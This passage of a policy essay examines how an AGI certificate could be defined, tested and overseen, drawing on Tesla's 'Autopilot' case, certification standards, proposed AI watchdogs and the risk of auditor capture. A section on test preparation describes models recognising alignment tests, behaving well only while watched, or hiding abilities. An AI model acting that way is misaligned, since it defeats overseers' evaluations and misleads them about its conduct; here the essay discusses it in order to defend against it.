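| Published profile | Nine scores of 90 and one of 20 | An employer with a particular job in mind | It gives no verdict, and advertisements can quote only the 90s |

Levels make each mistake less serious, because a system just below a boundary loses one level rather than the whole title. But with five levels, the panel would have to set four pass marks and imagine four borderline systems that nobody has seen.

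If a yes-or-no certificate requires a system to pass a test of every ability, high scores on the others can't make up for a lack of memory. But this rule also rejects many systems that deserve to pass. Suppose a system is good enough at all ten abilities and has a 95 per cent chance of passing each test. If the errors are independent, it will pass all ten only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Retakes would help it, but they would also give systems that should fail more chances to pass by luck.

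The British driving test combines the two approaches. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but one serious fault fails them, because parking well doesn't make up for driving through a red light. An AGI certificate could require an average of at least 75 and a score of at least 50 on every ability. The invented system would fail on memory, while one that scored 74 on memory and 90 on everything else would pass. This seems the most sensible rule for a single verdict, especially with the profile printed underneath, though a panel would have to justify both numbers.

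### What drivers expect of "Autopilot"

Most people will see only the name on the certificate. Driving automation is a useful precedent because it has had both a technical scale and ambitious product names for years.

The scale comes from SAE International, an engineering association, and runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (the car can drive itself anywhere). At Level 2, the car can steer and control its speed, but a person has to supervise all the time. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the person must take over when asked. At Level 4, it needs no human backup within its limits, such as a particular city. Electrek (2024) put both of Tesla's systems, Autopilot and the more capable Full Self-Driving, at Level 2, and Waymo's driverless taxis at Level 4. The levels mainly describe who is responsible for the driving, so two products of very different quality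 can be at the same level.

Teoh (2020), in *What's in a name?*, tested what the names alone suggest to people. He works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers. In 2018 it telephoned a nationally representative sample of 2,005 drivers, gave each the names of two Level 2 systems chosen at random from five, and asked what would be safe to do while using them. According to AASHTO Journal's *IIHS Studies Find Motorists Get ‘Confused’ by Vehicle Automation Technology*, the interviewers didn't mention the brands or describe the systems.

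Drivers in the survey were more likely to think each behaviour was safe with "Autopilot" than with any other system name. Car Throttle's *Using Names Like 'Autopilot' For Assistance Systems Is Misleading, Survey Suggests* reports that 48 per cent thought they could safely take their hands off the wheel with Autopilot, compared with 33 per cent for Nissan's ProPilot Assist and 21 per cent for Traffic Jam Assist, a name used by Audi and Acura. Digital Trends reports that six per cent thought they could doze off with Autopilot on. It also notes that Cadillac's Super Cruise, not Autopilot, was the system that let drivers take their hands off the wheel in the right conditions.

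The names were assigned at random, so they very probably caused the difference. But some respondents must have known that Autopilot was Tesla's, so the effect may reflect Tesla's reputation as well as the word. Tesla objected that the survey did not represent its owners, and said that anyone opposed to "Autopilot" should presumably also oppose "automobile".

In 2016, after German regulators called the name Autopilot misleading, Tesla commissioned a survey of 675 of its German customers. *Tesla to Germany* (Korosec, 2016) reports the survey's conclusion that 98 per cent understood the system. In the results Tesla published, 7 per cent, or about 47 people, said the name had made them believe the car was fully autonomous. But this was the last of seven questions, and earlier ones had reminded owners of the on-screen warning to keep their hands on the wheel. Few people would want to admit to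 the mistake after that reminder.

The two surveys can both be roughly right, because owners have seen the warnings and most drivers haven't. An AI company could similarly show that its regular customers know the limits of its "AGI", while people who only read the headline think it can do more than it can. But people can overestimate a technology even when no product's name misleads them. Which? (2019) cites a 2018 survey in which more than half of British drivers believed they could already buy a car that drives itself.

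### California's case against Tesla

In November 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) filed accusations against Tesla over the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and over a sentence on Tesla's website that promised trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". An administrative judge heard the case in July 2025 and proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state. California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department accepted the judge's finding that both terms were misleading, but softened the penalty. Tesla could keep making cars, and it had 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" before it faced a suspension of sales.

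Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that the judge considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing. She found "Autopilot" ambiguous in a way that misled people and "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" literally. In a passage quoted in Guessing Headlights' *Tesla faces a 90-day Ultimatum in California*, the judge said a reasonable consumer probably would believe that a car with this feature could travel safely without a driver's constant attention.

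She used both of the standards that people propose for AGI. She interpreted the names by what consumers would expect, then used the technical facts to decide whether the cars met those expectations. The Level 2 classification had been available all along, but it didn't correct the impression that the names gave.

Tesla had already changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". By February 2026 it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, so it avoided the suspension, according to the California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026). Tesla still sued that month to overturn the decision. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the department never proved that consumers were misled. Tesla also says nobody could buy or use the features without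 seeing clear and repeated statements that they don't make the car autonomous, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the suit yet. If Tesla wins on the second point, an AI company might be able to sell a modest system as "AGI" as long as its disclaimers are honest.

Private buyers have had more trouble. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that in October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that Tesla customers could not sue as a group over self-driving claims, because they hadn't shown that they had all seen the same statement about the cars' hardware on Tesla's website. The court did not rule that the claims were true. A certificate printed on every product would make it easier to prove what buyers had seen, but somebody would still have to stop companies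 from using the name without the certificate. The DMV could put pressure on Tesla because Tesla needs its licence to sell cars in California, but an AI company needs no comparable licence to sell a model there.

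## Who could issue an AGI certificate, and who would check the issuer?

A company could set up an institute, pay it to certify a model as AGI, and publish the certificate. A regulator might object later, as California's did to "Autopilot", but by then customers and investors would have acted on the announcement. Ordinary product certification divides the work among organisations that check one another, which makes this kind of self-certification harder. The same arrangement could work for AGI, but it would lack an agreed definition to certify against.

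### Who does what in a certification scheme

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish the standards that many certification schemes follow. The standards distinguish four jobs:

| Role | What it does | Main standard | What it would do for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme owner | Writes the rules, including what to test and how often | ISO/IEC 17067 | Choose the definition and the pass mark |
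| Testing laboratory | Runs the tests and reports the results | ISO/IEC 17025 | Test the system and the human comparison group |
| Certification body | Reviews the results and grants or refuses the certificate | ISO/IEC 17065 | Decide whether the system meets the definition |
| Accreditation body | Checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial | ISO/IEC 17011 | Check that the testers can run these tests properly |

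Suppose a manufacturer wants a safety certificate for a kettle. A laboratory boils samples dry, measures how hot the handles get and sends the results to the certification body. Someone there who took no part in the testing decides whether to issue the certificate. The certificate names the exact model, the standard it meets and, if the scheme sets one, an expiry date. It doesn't cover next year's model or how well the kettle works.

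Under some schemes, the certifier keeps testing kettles from the factory or from shops. The manufacturer must report any change that might affect the result, such as a thinner handle. If the kettle stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend the certificate, narrow what it covers or withdraw it. The manufacturer can appeal to people who had no part in the decision. When the certificate expires, the scheme's rules determine how much of the testing the laboratory must repeat.

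One organisation may do several of these jobs, and many certifiers own both a scheme and a laboratory. The accreditation body's check then matters more, because it comes from outside the organisation. Accreditation bodies in different countries also evaluate each other.

An accreditation body knows no better than anyone else what AGI means. It can refuse a plainly unsuitable scheme and catch a laboratory that miscounts results. But if the scheme owner chooses a plausible definition that leaves out something important, the certificate will be misleading even if the laboratory and certifier do their jobs well. This rarely matters for kettles, because people broadly agree on what makes a kettle safe.

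Buyers can also easily mistake what has been certified. A company can earn an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by meeting the standard's requirements for how an organisation manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's procedures and doesn't measure how capable its models are.

Even in safety certification, checking a company's procedures can miss a bad product. In the 2000s the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with unapproved industrial silicone. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system but announced its visits, and staff hid the evidence beforehand. European rules now require some unannounced visits.

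### The UN panel's certificate for safe AGI

The best-known proposal with both "certification" and "AGI" in its name comes from a panel of nine experts, including Yoshua Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked for the panel in 2024. The council consists of former presidents of the Assembly (dw2, 2025, *Governance of the transition to AGI*), so it can advise governments but not bind them.

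In its 2025 report, the panel asks the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider an observatory to track progress, a certification system, a treaty, and a study of whether the UN needs an AGI agency. The section on certification, "International System of Best Practices and Certification for Secure and Trustworthy AGI", doesn't describe a system. Its only paragraph repeats a general statement from earlier in the report about the need for robust governance. The repetition appears both in the English text that dw2 quotes and in the Dutch translation, UNCPGA's *Governance van de overgang naar kunstmatige algemene intelligentie (AGI)* (2025), so it is probably an editing mistake in the original.

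The panel's chair, Jerome Glenn, filled in some of the missing details a year later in slides for the council, *Artificial General Intelligence* (Glenn, 2026). He describes a safety certificate covering "AGI security, development, and usage". A certifier would verify that a system is aligned with human values, under control and not deceptive, and that its developers built it securely. The slides don't specify any tests, who would run them, or how a developer could appeal.

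A certificate of safe AGI also needs a rule for deciding which systems are AGI, if only to establish who has to apply. The summary of the panel's report describes AGI as matching or exceeding human intelligence in "diverse" cognitive tasks, but the introduction requires this for "most" cognitive tasks. Glenn notes that some people think systems have already met the first description. A developer that wanted to avoid an inspection could use the second to claim that its system doesn't qualify. A developer that wanted publicity could apply early and advertise its safety certificate as proof that it had built AGI.

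In earlier work, the same chair's organisation, The Millennium Project (2024), asked experts how a UN agency should certify national systems for licensing nonmilitary AGI. Each country would license its own developers, and the UN agency would check the licensing, much as an accreditation body checks a certifier. This seems more realistic than having the UN test every model. But it leaves out military systems, and a government might be reluctant to let foreigners inspect how it licenses its most valuable companies.

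Progress has been slow. The panel sent its report to the president of the General Assembly in 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025). In May 2026 Glenn's slides still listed the special session as an idea for discussion. The UN has since set up a separate scientific panel on AI, but the slides quote Bengio as saying that it has no working group on AGI. The United States opposed even that panel, according to the Fair Observer opinion article *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026). An AGI certificate would be of limited use if the American government rejected it, because most leading developers are American.

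### Hassabis's "frontier-class" models

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made a more detailed proposal in July 2026. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* calls for the United States to create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes FINRA as a private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street under the oversight of a federal agency.

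The body would first choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each, and classify any model that met the thresholds as "frontier-class". It would then assess frontier-class models for dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, attempts to get round safety restrictions, and signs of deception. At first, developers would submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the assessment had proved reliable, no one could deploy a frontier-class model in the American market unless it had passed. Models below the thresholds would be exempt.

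The first stage measures capability and the second measures safety, and neither certifies AGI. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and thinks it is probably only a few years away, so he presumably doesn't regard today's frontier-class models as AGI.

"Frontier-class" would also be a poor substitute for the AGI label, because the body would keep raising the thresholds as AI improves. A model could be frontier-class in 2027 and lose the label in 2028 without having changed. That makes sense for a regulator that wants to inspect the strongest models of the day. But if AGI means human-level ability, a system that has it shouldn't lose the label because a better one comes along.

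Google DeepMind would have an interest in almost every part of Hassabis's proposal. It would help pay for the body and be among the first companies to have models assessed, and the body would consult it on the first tests. The proposal offers some protection, because the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the body would eventually write its own secret tests.

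Other countries might have a different complaint, because an American body would set thresholds that could apply to models from anywhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* uses the term "definitional sovereignty" for a country's ability to contest, certify against and revise a definition that somebody else wrote. Hassabis hopes the American scheme will lead to international standards, but he doesn't say how a developer in France or China could challenge a threshold before then.

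Dario Amodei of Anthropic would prefer a government agency. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares his idea to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, and reports that from its first day the agency could block a release. The industry would no longer control the certifier's budget, but it might still influence the work. The FAA has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do much of the certification, partly because they know the aircraft best. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, investigators criticized how much the FAA had delegated, and Congress tightened the rules. An AI agency would have the same trouble hiring people who understand the newest models as well as their makers do.

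Hassabis told Axios that he wanted the body he had proposed to be running before the end of 2026. Sam Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", according to Hindustan Times. But the agreement that American companies signed with the White House that September did not create such a body.

### State bills and the White House accord

Three state measures involve outsiders in different ways. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, comes closest to certification. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would get some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The attorney general would check the issuers. But if several certifiers competed for the same developers, the most lenient might get the most business.

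AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, proposed that AI auditors enrol with a state agency and that the public be able to report their misconduct. A register helps exclude auditors known to have cheated, but enrolment alone doesn't show that an auditor is competent. Illinois SB 315 covers auditing the developers of the most advanced models but doesn't address classifying the models.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and fits on one page. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, whom Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names. Each company promises four layers of protection:

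1. Controls that monitor its models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical threats.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
3. An external auditor or evaluator that assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", according to the text printed in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), so much depends on what the company intends. If one company checks 1 per cent of its AI agents' sessions for signs of hacking and another checks half, both sets of controls could be operating as intended, and both companies could get a clean report. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common auditor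 or single method of testing, although the companies promise to meet and develop standards.

In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, when they also aim to have the board committees meet, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the government's task force on the subject, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials keep the power to verify compliance. "We're not just going to sit around and wait," he said in an interview quoted in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. This arrangement would give the auditors some oversight, but it is still only a suggestion.

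The accord may still gain some legal force. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A court could then hold a company's failure to hire an auditor against it.

None of these measures certifies AGI. The accord's title could easily suggest otherwise, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter, the new term for now means the same as the old one in federal law. That definition is broad enough to cover a spam filter. An AI company could truthfully say that an independent auditor had examined it under the Accord on Super Intelligence, and many people would think the company had built a superintelligence.

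The order also called for a proposed legal definition of super intelligence by late November. Only Congress could adopt the definition, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish the proposal.

These arrangements differ most in who chooses the checker:

| Arrangement | What an outsider would check | Who would choose the outsider | Who would check the outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel | Whether an AGI is safe | Not specified | Not specified, though the 2024 survey raised a UN agency |
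| Hassabis's standards body | Whether a model is frontier-class, then whether it is safe | Nobody, since the body would run the assessment with federal agencies | The federal government |
| SB 813, as introduced | Whether a model meets a certifier's safety standards | The developer, from a list | The attorney general |
| AB 1405, as introduced | Depends on the audit | Usually the company under audit | A state agency, with complaints from the public |
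| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work as the company intended | The company | The company's board, and perhaps officials |

### When the developer pays the tester

A tester that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Some of the best evidence on this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe an experiment with 473 factories. About half kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers assigned auditors to the rest at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements.

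Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the legal limit. The factories also reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report. The experiment introduced random assignment, a central fund and repeat measurements together, so it can't show which mattered most. An AGI scheme would therefore be wise to copy all three.

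This would be harder to do with AI. Gujarat had plenty of people who could measure smoke from a chimney, but very few organisations can test a leading AI model well. If a scheme had only four laboratories, each would expect to test the same developers again, and its staff might hope to work for them. The industry as a whole would also still pay for a central fund, so developers could press for a smaller budget even if none of them could punish a particular tester.

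Honest testers can also produce a false result if the developer can choose which result to publish. Suppose a system's true score is 73, the pass mark is 75, and results from honest laboratories vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single laboratory would pass the system about 16 per cent of the time. If the developer pays five laboratories and publishes only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 58 per cent.

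Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering trials before they begin, so that other people can ask about any that go unreported. An AGI scheme could require developers to register every official attempt and publish every result. Certifiers usually keep failed applications confidential, and some developers might refuse to apply under this rule. Developers could also still rehearse in private, but they could no longer take the official test five times and report only the best result.

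### When the model is prepared for the test

Hassabis would deal with models trained towards the test by replacing worn-out benchmarks, perhaps every quarter, and eventually using tests that developers never see. A tester can also check for this kind of training by comparing a model's score on published practice tasks with its score on new tasks of the same difficulty. A model that scores 92 per cent on the practice tasks and 71 per cent on the new ones has probably learned the practice tasks rather than the skill.

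A new test may be easier than the last one, so a system that failed in January could pass in April without improving. Exam boards handle this by repeating a few secret questions in each edition and using them to adjust scores when the rest of the paper is easier or harder. But every repeat gives the developer another chance to see those questions, especially if the model runs on the developer's own computers.

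Another problem arises if the product behaves differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. European regulators have since added tests on ordinary roads.

An AI model may do something similar without anyone having programmed it to. The UN panel's report cites a finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 often recognised that its alignment was being tested. This is worrying for a safety certificate, since a model could behave well only while it was being tested. A model that recognises a test for an AGI certificate can hide an ability, but it can't display one that it lacks unless it cheats.

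Testers could buy the AI product under another name, as ordinary customers would, and mix test tasks with real work, which would be the equivalent of testing cars on the road. They could then compare the results with those from the official laboratory. This works best for short tasks. It would be hard to disguise a week-long test in which 30 copies of the model start new jobs beside human beginners, and the developer might notice the account. Hassabis also wants models to produce reasoning that people can read, which could reveal that a model is treating a task as a possible test, but the written reasoning may not include everything that affected the model's answer.

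### When the certified version changes

OpenAI promoted a successor to Astra less than three months after Astra's release. If certifying Astra had taken three months, OpenAI would already have been replacing it when the certificate arrived. Smaller changes are harder to notice, because a developer can change the hidden instructions a model receives, its memory features or the rules for sending easy questions to a cheaper model without changing the product's name.

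The kettle rules would help here. A certificate could cover one exact version with one harness, require the developer to report changes, and lapse if a change was large. But someone has to decide what counts as large, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a new harness alone can change a score.

Repeating the whole test after each update would be far too expensive. A regular spot check would be cheaper. If an update cut the system's success rate on a set of short tasks from 80 to 70 per cent, a check with about 110 fresh tasks would detect the drop four times in five. A tester that accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and runs the check every week should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, so it would need to repeat the check before suspending a certificate. Short tasks also wouldn't show whether an update had made the system worse at learning over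 several weeks, which might be the ability the certificate was for.

### Wanting the label, or avoiding it

Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry "significant prestige". In his plan, it would eventually bring compulsory checks before release. A start-up looking for investors might train a model specifically to cross the thresholds, while an established company might submit a version that stays just below them to avoid the checks.

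Companies that want to avoid duties won't apply for a voluntary certificate. A regulator can deal with this if it has the power to test a model on its own initiative, with the best harness it can build, and to punish a developer that hides what the model can do. The European Commission's power to designate a model below the computing threshold is a partial precedent. These powers don't cover a model that the developer uses only internally, unless the law also gives inspectors access to it.

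Regulators could help by attaching duties to particular dangers rather than to the title of AGI. A company would then gain nothing by denying that its system was AGI. It would still have a reason to claim the title falsely, but the certifier could concentrate on checking for that.

Trademark law offers some protection against false claims. In the United States, a scheme owner can register a certification mark, such as a logo, and sue anyone who uses it without permission. The owner can't sell the kind of product it certifies under that mark, or refuse the mark to a product that meets its standard. But nobody could register the term "AGI" and stop others from using it, because it is the ordinary name for the technology. A developer whose system failed the test could still announce that it had built AGI, as long as it left out the logo. Someone would have to persuade a court or a consumer regulator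 that the announcement was misleading, and the failed test would be useful evidence.

### What a certificate might look like

The product, the scheme and all the results in the specimen below are invented. The specimen uses one possible definition of AGI, based on learning new jobs. Its scheme picks testers at random and pays them from a central fund.

| **SPECIMEN ONLY** | **Certificate of conformity with an AGI definition** |
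|---|---|
| **Product** | Example-1, version 1.4.2, as sold to business customers. Later versions are not covered. |
| **Harness** | Developer's own, version 3, with a web browser, a tool for running code and notes kept between sessions. One attempt per occupation, at the highest reasoning setting. |
| **Definition used** | After one week's training, does an unfamiliar computer-based job at least as well as the median human beginner, in at least 80% of the occupations tested. |
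| **Comparison group** | 300 adults who finished secondary school, ten for each occupation, with no experience of the job and the same training. |
| **Pass mark** | 24 of 30 occupations. A panel of 20 judges set it before testing, and 14 of them would have accepted 24 or fewer. |
| **Result** | 26 of 30, or 87% (95% interval: 70% to 95%). **Meets the definition above.** |
| **Occupations failed** | Event planner, insurance investigator, video editor, interior designer. |
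| **Result with a plain harness** | 19 of 30, or 63% (95% interval: 46% to 78%). Does not meet the definition. |
| **Earlier attempts** | One. Version 1.3 failed with 21 of 30. |
| **Tests not run** | Physical work, memory beyond one month, safety, and whether the system has feelings. |
| **Tester and funder** | Laboratory drawn by lot from four accredited ones. Paid from a fund to which all applicants contribute, including this developer. |
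| **Valid** | 1 March to 31 August 2027, or until the model or harness changes in a way that could affect the result. |
| **Appeals and complaints** | Anyone may challenge the result within 60 days. Three people who took no part in the decision will hear the challenge and publish their reasons. |

The interval in the result matters because 30 occupations are a small sample of the hundreds that people do at a computer. A system that could match beginners in only 70 per cent of them would still reach 24 out of 30 by luck about one time in six. With two attempts, its chance of passing at least once would be about 29 per cent, so a buyer should check the line on earlier attempts before relying on the verdict.
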